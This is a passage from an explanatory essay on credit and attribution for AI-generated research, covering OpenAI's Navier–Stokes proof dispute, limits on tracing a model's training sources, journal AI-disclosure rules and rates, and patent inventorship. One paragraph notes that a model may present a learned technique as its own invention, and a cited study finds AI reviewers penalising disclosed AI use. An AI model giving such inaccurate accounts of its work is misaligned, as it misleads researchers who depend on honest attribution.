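| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean and start making it readable | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumors that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
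| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumors | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a forced Navier–Stokes blowup, about 88 hours after the first of them started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean; Buckmaster has two calls with its researchers | OpenAI for the check, Buckmaster for the calls |
| 7 September | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and his statement at 11:58 p.m. Eastern time | Scientific American |
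| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof of statements C and D | OpenAI |

OpenAI started by giving each of the four statements, along with some easier problems, to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of the easier problems and found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI says it then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes because of this result.

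If the agents working on Euler started when the others did, they finished on 3 or 4 September, at about the time Buckmaster's email arrived. In the email, as he quotes it, Buckmaster confirmed that he and Alpöge had a result they were confident in, but he did not name an equation or a method. Anyone who looked him up would have learned that he studies fluids. OpenAI's explanation for concentrating on Navier–Stokes is plausible, but the dates alone can't show whether the email also influenced that choice.

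In his September statement, Buckmaster said he and Alpöge believed they also had a blowup for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker viscosity. They held that paper back because the Lean check had not finished. He also wrote that OpenAI had offered during the calls to describe the pair as the "closest humans to the problem". We can't tell from their progress by then whether their drafts had helped OpenAI.

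### Two accounts of the calls

Buckmaster says OpenAI made two proposals on 6 September. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI, twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster refused both proposals and said he would make the story public if OpenAI went ahead, he received the reply "Why would you ruin your career?"

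Bubeck gave his version in posts covered by The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. By his account, they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, when he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for the career remark and said he had retracted it immediately.

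The two men may be describing the same request. If the pair had a claim to the Navier–Stokes paper, leaving Alpöge off it would take away his credit. If the proof belonged to OpenAI, Alpöge had no authorship to lose, but Buckmaster had no claim to authorship either. Five weeks after rejecting human authorship for AI-generated proofs, OpenAI was offering lead authorship of one to Buckmaster, who says he had not seen it. Acknowledging the model would have made the paper more honest, but Buckmaster would still have been credited as an author for something other than finding the proof.

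Bubeck's first message to Alpöge was even more generous, offering the pair "all the academic accolades" for the result. OpenAI believed then that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes themselves, which explains much of the offer. When it learned that they had solved forced Euler, it recognized their priority for that result and kept the credit for Navier–Stokes.

They also disagreed about how much people had contributed. Bubeck wrote in his message that the model had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own post partly supports Buckmaster, because it describes staff choosing problems, moving agents between them, giving agents the Euler solution, and using Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The staff seem to have done a good deal of managing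 but little or none of the mathematics. No one has independently confirmed either account of the private calls.

### What OpenAI denied

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked on the calls whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer about training. In his statement he added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

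In its post of 8 September, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was released. It said that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem." Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for this purpose, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI said in the post that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

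OpenAI went further the next evening in a statement to the *New York Times*, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem...*. The company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. This denial covers the most important period, because the pair's breakthrough came on 15 August, but it doesn't cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts or mention Alpöge's. The company's two statements are therefore consistent if the data it could not rule out was older or was Alpöge's.

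Besides the timing, Buckmaster found the method suspicious. He wrote that almost nobody else was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not choose that route within a few days. But statements C and D concern exactly this kind of blowup, with a smooth force, and OpenAI had assigned them to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. We would expect that similarity if both groups started from the same published work, so it is weak evidence of a leak.

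This also means that much of the credit belongs to people on neither side. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said that he was very happy for Buckmaster, but that it would have been nice to do it themselves.

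### Why the source of an idea is hard to trace

A language model learns by making small adjustments to billions of numbers as it processes its training text. This leaves no record of which text led to which adjustment, so nobody can look up the source of an idea the model later produces. Asking the model doesn't help much either. For the August results, OpenAI published chapters in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together". These accounts can help a reader understand a proof, but a model that cannot identify where it learned a technique may well describe it as its own invention.

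The company that trained the model can search its training data for a particular draft, and its agents' logs for the pages they opened and the messages they exchanged. The group of agents that solved Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. If the draft appears in neither place, the question is largely settled. If it does appear in the training data, someone still has to find out whether it made a difference. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the draft and see whether it still finds the proof, repeating this enough times to rule out luck. According to Quanta Magazine, Bubeck put the computing cost of OpenAI's effort at several million dollars, which did not include training the model.

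So OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is partly an honest description of how these models work, and readers shouldn't take it as a confession. But outsiders cannot do even the easy searches. The Next Web listed facts that would help, such as which OpenAI products and subscription plans the pair used, whether the terms let the company train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. While only OpenAI can see this information, people who distrust the company have no good reason to be reassured.

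Thom, whose theorem lay behind the soficity proof, ran into this problem in August. He and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of his work with Kun in ChatGPT, including the problem of matching expanders, the step that Astra supplied. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered its training data or been available to the model as it worked. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) recounts that he received a one-line reply saying this had not happened. After reading OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, he called the earlier answer unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He had switched off model training in his settings on 29 June, but that did not cover earlier conversations.

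Thom was also surprised that Astra had followed his approach, because most researchers favored a different one. The similarity is suggestive, but anyone trying to combine the two published theorems would have had to match the expanders, so Astra could have reached the same step without his chats. Thom did not claim to have proof. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), he argued that only OpenAI has the information needed to settle the question and that it should disclose it. He added that removing a person's name from a conversation does not remove the mathematical idea. De-identification protects privacy, but it makes attribution harder because it removes the name needed to give credit.

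Ideas can also spread without any transfer of data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company's effort began with a rumor. A company might think there is a 2% chance that its model can solve some famous problem this week, then hear that a rival has solved it. If such a rumor is twelve times as likely to circulate when the model can solve the problem as when it can't, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 24 to 98, or a chance of about 20%. That makes an attempt costing millions of dollars look far more sensible, even though nobody has shared any mathematics.

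The rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes was wrong, but it still led OpenAI to a correct proof. Mathematicians have no convention for crediting a rumor, and one would probably require no more than mentioning the rumor, as OpenAI did. But researchers now have a reason to keep quiet about their progress, and perhaps to keep it out of a competitor's software. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the question of whether AI labs are competing with their own customers.

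### A similar case in biology

Biologists had met a milder version of this problem in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that move between bacteria by exploiting viruses. These stretches build their own virus-like shells but need a virus's tail to enter a new cell. The group wanted to know how the same DNA had reached very different bacterial species, when any one virus usually infects only a few. After years of work they had found that the shells can pick up tails from many kinds of virus, but had not yet published this.

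The researchers asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses, the same question. Within two days, it proposed the mechanism they had found as its top suggestion. Penadés was so startled that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

*New Scientist* later reported that the system's background material included a 2023 paper by the group, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The group had assumed at the time that the tails came from viruses in the same cell. The system had to drop that assumption and combine the paper with other published findings, which Penadés said it had done. As with the non-sofic group, a result that had seemed entirely new was a useful combination of earlier ideas, some of them from the researchers it surprised.

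This case was easier to resolve because people knew what material the system had received for the task. The experiments also protected the claim of Penadés's group to credit. The AI co-scientist had only proposed a mechanism, while the biologists had evidence that it was real, so nobody could reasonably credit Google with the discovery. A mathematician with an unpublished proof has less protection, because a model that produces the proof also produces the evidence for the result.

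### How mathematicians and OpenAI responded

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medalists argued that solving famous problems is a way to gain understanding, but that AI companies treat it as a benchmark. They wrote that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, which "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

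The August papers are good evidence for the complaint about citations. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, rushing most clearly damaged the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable but published early because of pressure from OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized that the Euler paper could only be described as "AI slop".

During the week of rumors, Tao had also imagined how an earlier breakthrough might have gone if today's AI labs had existed. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other, and James Maynard soon found a better method. In Tao's version, as summarized in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, Zhang remains an adjunct lecturer and Maynard leaves mathematics. In reality, Maynard later won a Fields Medal and signed the declaration. The story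 illustrates why mathematicians care about more than whether a theorem gets proved, because credit for one result often gives a person the chance to work on the next.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but objected to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He did not want to tell the first group that their temperament is wrong. He also disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its best models, but has never taken money from it.

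Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was less sympathetic. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that machine-generated proofs extend this practice. He accepted that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes to the first person to solve a hard problem, but compared this to satellite navigation making the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary. This may be a fair answer to people who mourn the skill, but it leaves out the complaint about attribution. People whose work made a machine's success possible can still deserve a citation, even if the machine makes their skill obsolete.

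M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticized the declaration on different grounds in the same post. He pointed out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to change what the profession rewards. That seems right, and they are unusually well placed to do it because prize and hiring committees listen to them.

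OpenAI did change some of its practices. It began consulting an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 6 October it released hundreds of new results, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said they came with procedures for revising and citing the papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems with claimed full or partial solutions, but found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, a mathematician who suspected that an idea was theirs would have even less evidence than Miller or Thom had.

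Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew the procedure, the training data or the failure rate. He was too harsh about the failure rate, because OpenAI had published statistics on attempted problems, and Leech and colleagues could report that the model had tried about 4,000. His complaint about the training data, which matters more for attribution, still stands.

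The advisory group's first request was that companies stop testing their private models on hard mathematical problems, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting (Сизов, 2026, *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*). OpenAI openly continued such testing. At the end of October, Altman acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said that the work must go on (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*).

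On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results. This time the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. Such experts know the literature and are much more likely than a press office to notice a missing source.

The same post describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which is a reasonable warning that nobody has turned them into good papers yet. But the post also calls the results "new discoveries", and knowing whether a result is new requires comparing it to earlier work. If OpenAI wants credit for discoveries when it announces them, it should do that comparison first, rather than leave it to the shepherds or to the people whose ideas the model may have used.

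## Why researchers disclose or hide the use of AI

OpenAI publicizes how much of a proof its model produced, partly because it sells the model. Most researchers have the opposite incentive. A biologist who reports that an AI system suggested a paper's central hypothesis may get less credit from colleagues, who would probably never find out otherwise. Journals now require disclosure, but many authors seem to ignore the rules.

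### What authors have to disclose

Medical journals have fairly detailed rules on disclosing AI use. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which authors should name the tool they used and its purpose. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI to produce the work, and authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper. If they disclose nothing, the journal may have to take corrective action, and in some circumstances editors may treat the omission as misconduct.

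The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) says in its position statement *Authorship and AI tools* that authors who use AI to write, produce images, or collect and analyze data should disclose this in the methods section or a similar place. Authors often put the disclosure elsewhere. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports that one editor couldn't recall seeing a disclosure in a methods section, only in the acknowledgements at the end of papers.

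Publishers also differ on how much disclosure they ask for. Elsevier wants a separate declaration in the manuscript, while Springer Nature exempts AI-assisted copy editing. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) tells meeting-abstract authors to describe AI use in the research under Methods and to disclose AI-written text in a sentence at the end. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to revise or edit a paper but not when it checks the grammar. A chatbot asked to fix grammar will often rewrite the sentence, so even a careful author may not know which rule applies.

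An international group with COPE's support is drafting a common standard. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice et al., 2026) proposes that authors disclose any AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgment, even if a person later checked the output. Authors would ask whether a reviewer or reader in their field would reasonably need to know. By this test, a mathematician would have to report a key lemma that came from a chatbot, even if Lean had accepted it, but not the chatbot's corrections to the English.

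The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, is stricter than most journals. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, partly on the grounds that contributors to research should expect credit. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) said it would reject papers that had used language models extensively without disclosing it. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use. Authors must report AI help with hypotheses, experimental design, mathematical claims and the critical parts of proofs, but ICLR only recommends that they report help with editing or literature searches. Some of the boundaries are odd. For instance, authors must disclose AI that implements their methods, but ICLR only encourages them to disclose AI that writes their code.

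Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that even a complete disclosure statement documents what an AI system did but does not establish that the authors can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims.

### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared AI policies with AI use at 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had a policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu estimated AI-assisted writing from word patterns in 5.2 million abstracts, and found that it had grown about as fast at journals with a policy as at journals without one. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using an AI writing tool. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, when there was still only about one disclosure for every 40 papers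 with statistical signs of AI use.

That ratio probably overstates how many authors broke a rule. Word patterns can't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it polished, and many journals exempt polishing. He and Bu could also download open-access papers more easily than paywalled ones. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including many from behind paywalls, and found disclosures in 3.7% of those from 2025. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier and 1.3% at all other publishers combined. Cokyasar attributes the difference to Elsevier's request for a separate declaration. If that is right, the rates reflect where publishers ask for disclosure as much as how honest authors are.

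One way to estimate how often researchers hide AI use is to compare disclosures with signs of AI use at the same journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals. It flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, so it seldom mistakes human writing for AI writing. It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the journals required disclosure. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of abstracts, while only 9% of submissions came with a disclosure. The detector can't distinguish drafting from translation or editing, but these figures suggest that most authors who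 used AI didn't disclose it.

Other studies have counted what authors declare about their AI use when a journal or conference asks all of them. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers medical journals in the JAMA Network, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covers those of the BMJ Group. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cover computer science. The table also includes EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

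| Papers | Source | Where authors could disclose | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published since 2023, many fields | He and Bu | Mostly methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| 82,829 submitted to JAMA Network journals, 2023–2025 | Perlis and colleagues | Required question at submission | 2.7% |
| Engineering articles from 2025 | Cokyasar | Varies by publisher | 3.7% |
| 25,114 submitted to BMJ Group journals, 2024 | AlFayyad and colleagues | Required question at submission | 5.7% |
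| 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Mohapatra and Pruthi | Paper or checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 submitted to ICLR 2026 | Mohapatra and Pruthi | Separate section, encouraged | 64% |
| 160 submitted to ICLR 2027 | Leysen and colleagues | Separate section, compulsory | 99% |

The medical journals show that a compulsory question about AI use isn't enough by itself to get researchers to disclose it. In surveys, 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their work, far more than disclose it to the journals. They may not use it for every paper, but both groups of researchers suspect underreporting.

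At ICLR 2027, by contrast, 159 of the 160 papers reported AI help, and the other mentioned AI only as part of its method. Nobody claimed to have done without it. The compulsory section can't explain all of the rise from 64%, since computer scientists may use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it, and another year had passed since the previous conference. But it probably helped, because authors who want to hide their AI use now have to lie, whereas they could leave out an optional statement and say they forgot.

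Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure was most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, developed theory or proposed hypotheses, and seldom necessary when it had edited the text. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR 2026 disclosures mentioned editing, and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This may be partly because far more people use AI for editing. More worryingly, 95 unrelated submissions contained an identical statement that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves, which a detector classified as AI-generated.

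The 2027 statements are more candid, and 24 of them report that AI did research work largely on its own. But others are vague. Leysen and colleagues note that "assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting punctuation or producing most of the research. Such wording lets an author hide how much the AI did without lying.

### What disclosure costs an author

People seem to think less of those who admit to using AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed their AI use, including professors, analysts and designers, lost some of their audience's trust. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use, so disclosing is safer for someone who expects to get caught.

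Mirończuk describes an experiment closer to research, in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about a scientist who delegated part of a project. Participants trusted the scientist less, and expected less accurate work, when the scientist had delegated to a language model rather than a PhD student. But they were laypeople, and nobody told them whether the scientist had checked the output.

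The evidence from scientists is more mixed. According to Leysen and colleagues, Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three more highly than experts who had to guess, and most often preferred the edited one. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that revealing AI help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Evanko and Di Natale found that journals were more likely to reject manuscripts with AI-generated text before peer review, but those manuscripts may also have been worse.

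Giving reviewers the same paper with different AI-use statements would isolate the effect of disclosure. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has done this with human reviewers, but they did it with AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun using. For 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, they replaced each paper's statement with versions ranging from saying no AI was used to saying AI wrote the entire paper, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems.

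Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference to the ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, significantly lowered the ratings of three of the six reviewers. For the two language models among them, the average drop was between 0.13 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said AI had done everything, with drops ranging from 0.22 to 4.12 points. That was also the only statement about AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content, which may explain part of the penalty.

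Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's scores. Reviewers are inconsistent, so some accepted papers would be rejected on a second reading anyway. Disclosing the use of an agent led the three stricter reviewers to reject a further 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers. The effect depended heavily on how the conference used the scores. One reviewer, Jev, gives a probability for each rating. When the simulation ranked papers by Jev's average rating instead of its most likely one, disclosure led to the rejection of 77 of every 100 accepted papers, because many were just above the cutoff and even a small penalty pushed them below it.

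Writers and readers also disagree about when disclosure is needed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people about hypothetical cases, mostly involving everyday writing. When the writer let the AI take the lead, people imagining themselves as readers thought disclosure more necessary, but those imagining themselves as writers thought it less necessary. If researchers feel the same way, they will be least inclined to disclose the uses that readers most want to know about.

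### When hiding pays

An author gains by hiding AI use when $L > pF$, where $L$ is the credit lost by disclosing it, $p$ is the chance of detection and $F$ is the penalty for hiding it.

If disclosing AI use reduced a paper's value to its author by 20%, and hidden use had a 2% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the paper's value to deter hiding. An author whose paper is rejected or retracted loses roughly the paper's value, so that penalty would deter hiding only if the chance of detection were above 20%.

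The simulation by Leysen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *L* for disclosing the use of an AI agent. If disclosure causes 8 to 18 extra rejections per 100 papers, *L* is 8% to 18% of the value of acceptance. If hidden use has a 2% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to equal the value of four to nine accepted papers to make disclosure worthwhile. For editing, *L* was close to zero, so authors gain almost nothing by hiding it. We would therefore expect authors to disclose AI proofreading and hide their use of agents. Mohapatra and Pruthi's findings are consistent with this, but they don't prove that authors reason this way.

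Detection is also least likely for the contributions that matter most, because detectors recognize AI-written prose. If a mathematician gets the key idea of a proof from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words, the only evidence is in the chat history.

Some authors disclose their use of AI because they think it is right, even if it hurts them. The formula doesn't account for these authors, but they are still harmed when others don't disclose. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a 2025 survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Castellacci and colleagues point out that disclosure harms the individual but benefits the research system as a whole, and conclude that voluntary rules cannot fix the problem.

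### Three ways to change the calculation

Harsher penalties are the most obvious remedy, but they would also fall on people whom a detector wrongly flags. At the AACR's false-positive rate of 0.22%, 22 of every 10,000 authors who had not used AI would be punished. If the penalty harmed an author as much as losing ten papers, editors who knew about these errors might hesitate to impose it on anyone.

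Smaller penalties can deter people if getting caught once leads to a review of an author's other work. Someone who hides AI use in twenty papers, each with a 2% chance of detection, has about a 33% chance of getting caught at least once. If they then lost the value of all twenty, the expected loss would be about 6.6 papers' worth, more than the four gained by hiding. This assumes investigators can find AI use in old papers once they know to look, which will often be untrue.

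NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has already combined detection with penalties. In 2026 it used a detector on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence that people had been substantially involved in another 123. Asking for evidence in less certain cases seems wise, since it gives a wrongly flagged author a chance to answer. By contrast, a ban with little enforcement may quickly lose its effect. After the AACR journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, detections in reviews fell from 46 to 34 before rising again. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but by their counts it was 26%.

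Better detectors would raise *p* for AI-written text, but not for ideas, experiments or proofs that people describe in their own words. Reducing the credit authors lose by disclosing AI use is therefore probably the most promising remedy, and it deserves more attention than it has received.

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect AI statements without showing them to AI reviewers. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* proposes giving reviewers guidance on interpreting disclosures, since most guidance for reviewers covers only their own use of AI. Hiding the statement would protect authors better, but a reviewer who knows that an AI agent ran the experiments can check the code more carefully. A journal could get some of both benefits by showing reviewers the statement only after they have scored the paper, so that they use it to decide what to check.

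Requiring everyone to disclose AI use also helps. If a conference accepts a fixed share of papers and every paper's score falls by the same amount, nobody's chances would change. Weaver and colleagues are consulting researchers on whether journals should require a statement even from authors with nothing to report, as many already do for conflicts of interest. They worry that this would single out AI and add to the stigma. It seems at least as likely to reduce the stigma, because a statement that appears in every paper would no longer look like an admission of wrongdoing.

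Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, partly blames the rule that only humans can be authors for researchers hiding their use of AI. Since journals offer no other way to credit an AI system, researchers have an incentive to obscure its contribution and claim full credit. Caparelli Piochi would keep the rule but classify AI contributions on four levels, from a tool that carries out specified computations to a system that produces the core findings, and require a contribution statement for the top two. This would make disclosures easier to compare, but researchers would still have an incentive to pick too low a level.

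Authors should lose some credit when an AI system did the hard part, because hiring committees use papers to judge what a candidate can do. Journals can fairly eliminate the penalty to the paper, since AI planning doesn't make a sound experiment less sound. Disclosure can also hurt an author's reputation for ingenuity, but this is often accurate attribution, so some incentive to hide AI use will remain.

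### When honesty can cost the whole patent

The reason to hide the use of AI is clearest in patent applications, because an applicant who describes the AI's part accurately may not get a patent. In 2019 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the sole inventor. The Patent Office refused. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI system's help.

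In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), Ryan Abbott, a law professor who later represented Thaler, recounts that Thaler received a patent in 1998 for an invention he attributed to an earlier AI system. Thaler had named himself as the inventor and had not told the Patent Office about the system's role. He was turned down when he later credited an AI system as the inventor.

US law requires an inventor to have conceived the invention, which means having formed in their own mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be specific enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive further research, so a goal or a research plan does not qualify. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), a dispute over the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cells, the Federal Circuit held that to conceive a substance, an inventor must know how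 to obtain it and be able to distinguish it from other substances, for example by its structure. Knowing only what the substance does is not enough.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the system returns a structure that works. If the chemist discloses that the system came up with the structure, a court might find that no human conceived the molecule, and then nobody could patent it. The chemist is therefore better off claiming a larger part in the design or not mentioning the AI.

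In the earlier formula, *L* is now the value of the entire patent. If the only penalty for hiding the AI's role is that a court later cancels the patent, *F* is at most that value, so *L* exceeds *pF* unless detection is certain. The threat of losing the patent therefore cannot deter hiding by itself.

Inventors also face criminal penalties if the declaration they sign is willfully false, and courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the Patent Office about something that mattered. But the office normally presumes that the named inventors are the right ones, so the question tends to come up only if a rival challenges the patent in court. The rival can then demand documents, possibly including the prompts. Most patents never reach a courtroom, so this risk is small for most owners, but it is serious for the maker of a best-selling drug.

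The chemist could also keep the invention secret, since trade secret law does not require a human inventor. Secrecy works well for a manufacturing process that competitors never see, but badly for a drug, because competitors can analyze the pills. Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose of patents, which give inventors exclusive rights for up to 20 years from filing in exchange for publishing how their inventions work. If a company chooses secrecy, the public doesn't learn what the AI did or what it found.

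If AI is a tool, researchers arguably have no need to hide its use. A chemist doesn't hide the use of a spectrometer, because nobody thinks the spectrometer might be the inventor. The US Patent Office moved toward this view in November 2025. Its February 2024 guidance had required a human to contribute significantly to each claimed invention, using a test that courts had developed for deciding which of several people were joint inventors. Applicants therefore had to consider whether the AI system's share was too large, almost as if it were a colleague. In the new guidance, the office withdrew that approach, compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and software, and said that the ordinary conception test applies whether or not an inventor used AI.

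This guidance should remove the temptation to hide the use of AI in many cases. A chemist who designs a molecule and has an AI system predict whether it will be stable can now say so without much worry. The guidance does less for a chemist who received a finished structure from the system, because a human still has to have conceived the molecule, and reading and understanding the output may not count. Someone can invent a substance by recognizing the value of an accidental result, but not by learning of a complete invention from a colleague, and an AI system's answer resembles a colleague's suggestion at least as much as an accident. The guidance also doesn't bind the courts, so an applicant who is frank about the AI's part could still lose the patent years later.

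If courts accept that reading the output is enough, applicants will have little reason to lie, but the inventor's name on a patent will be weaker evidence of who worked out the invention. Germany's highest civil court found a way to reduce that problem in Thaler's case. In 2024 it too required a human inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention, so he could disclose the machine's role without giving up the patent.

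## Who checks AI-generated results, and what they gain by it

Researchers can disclose exactly what an AI system did and still publish something false, so someone has to check the result. The checker usually gets far less credit than whoever announced it. Experimental scientists had this problem long before AI could write papers, but it matters more now that results take so little work to produce.

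### Why checking earns so little

Strevens defended the priority rule on the assumption that a second discovery of the same thing adds almost nothing. Romero (2017) replied in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that this holds only if the first result is right, and that scientists give credit before anyone knows whether it is. Referees judge whether an experiment's methods look sound, but they don't repeat the experiment.

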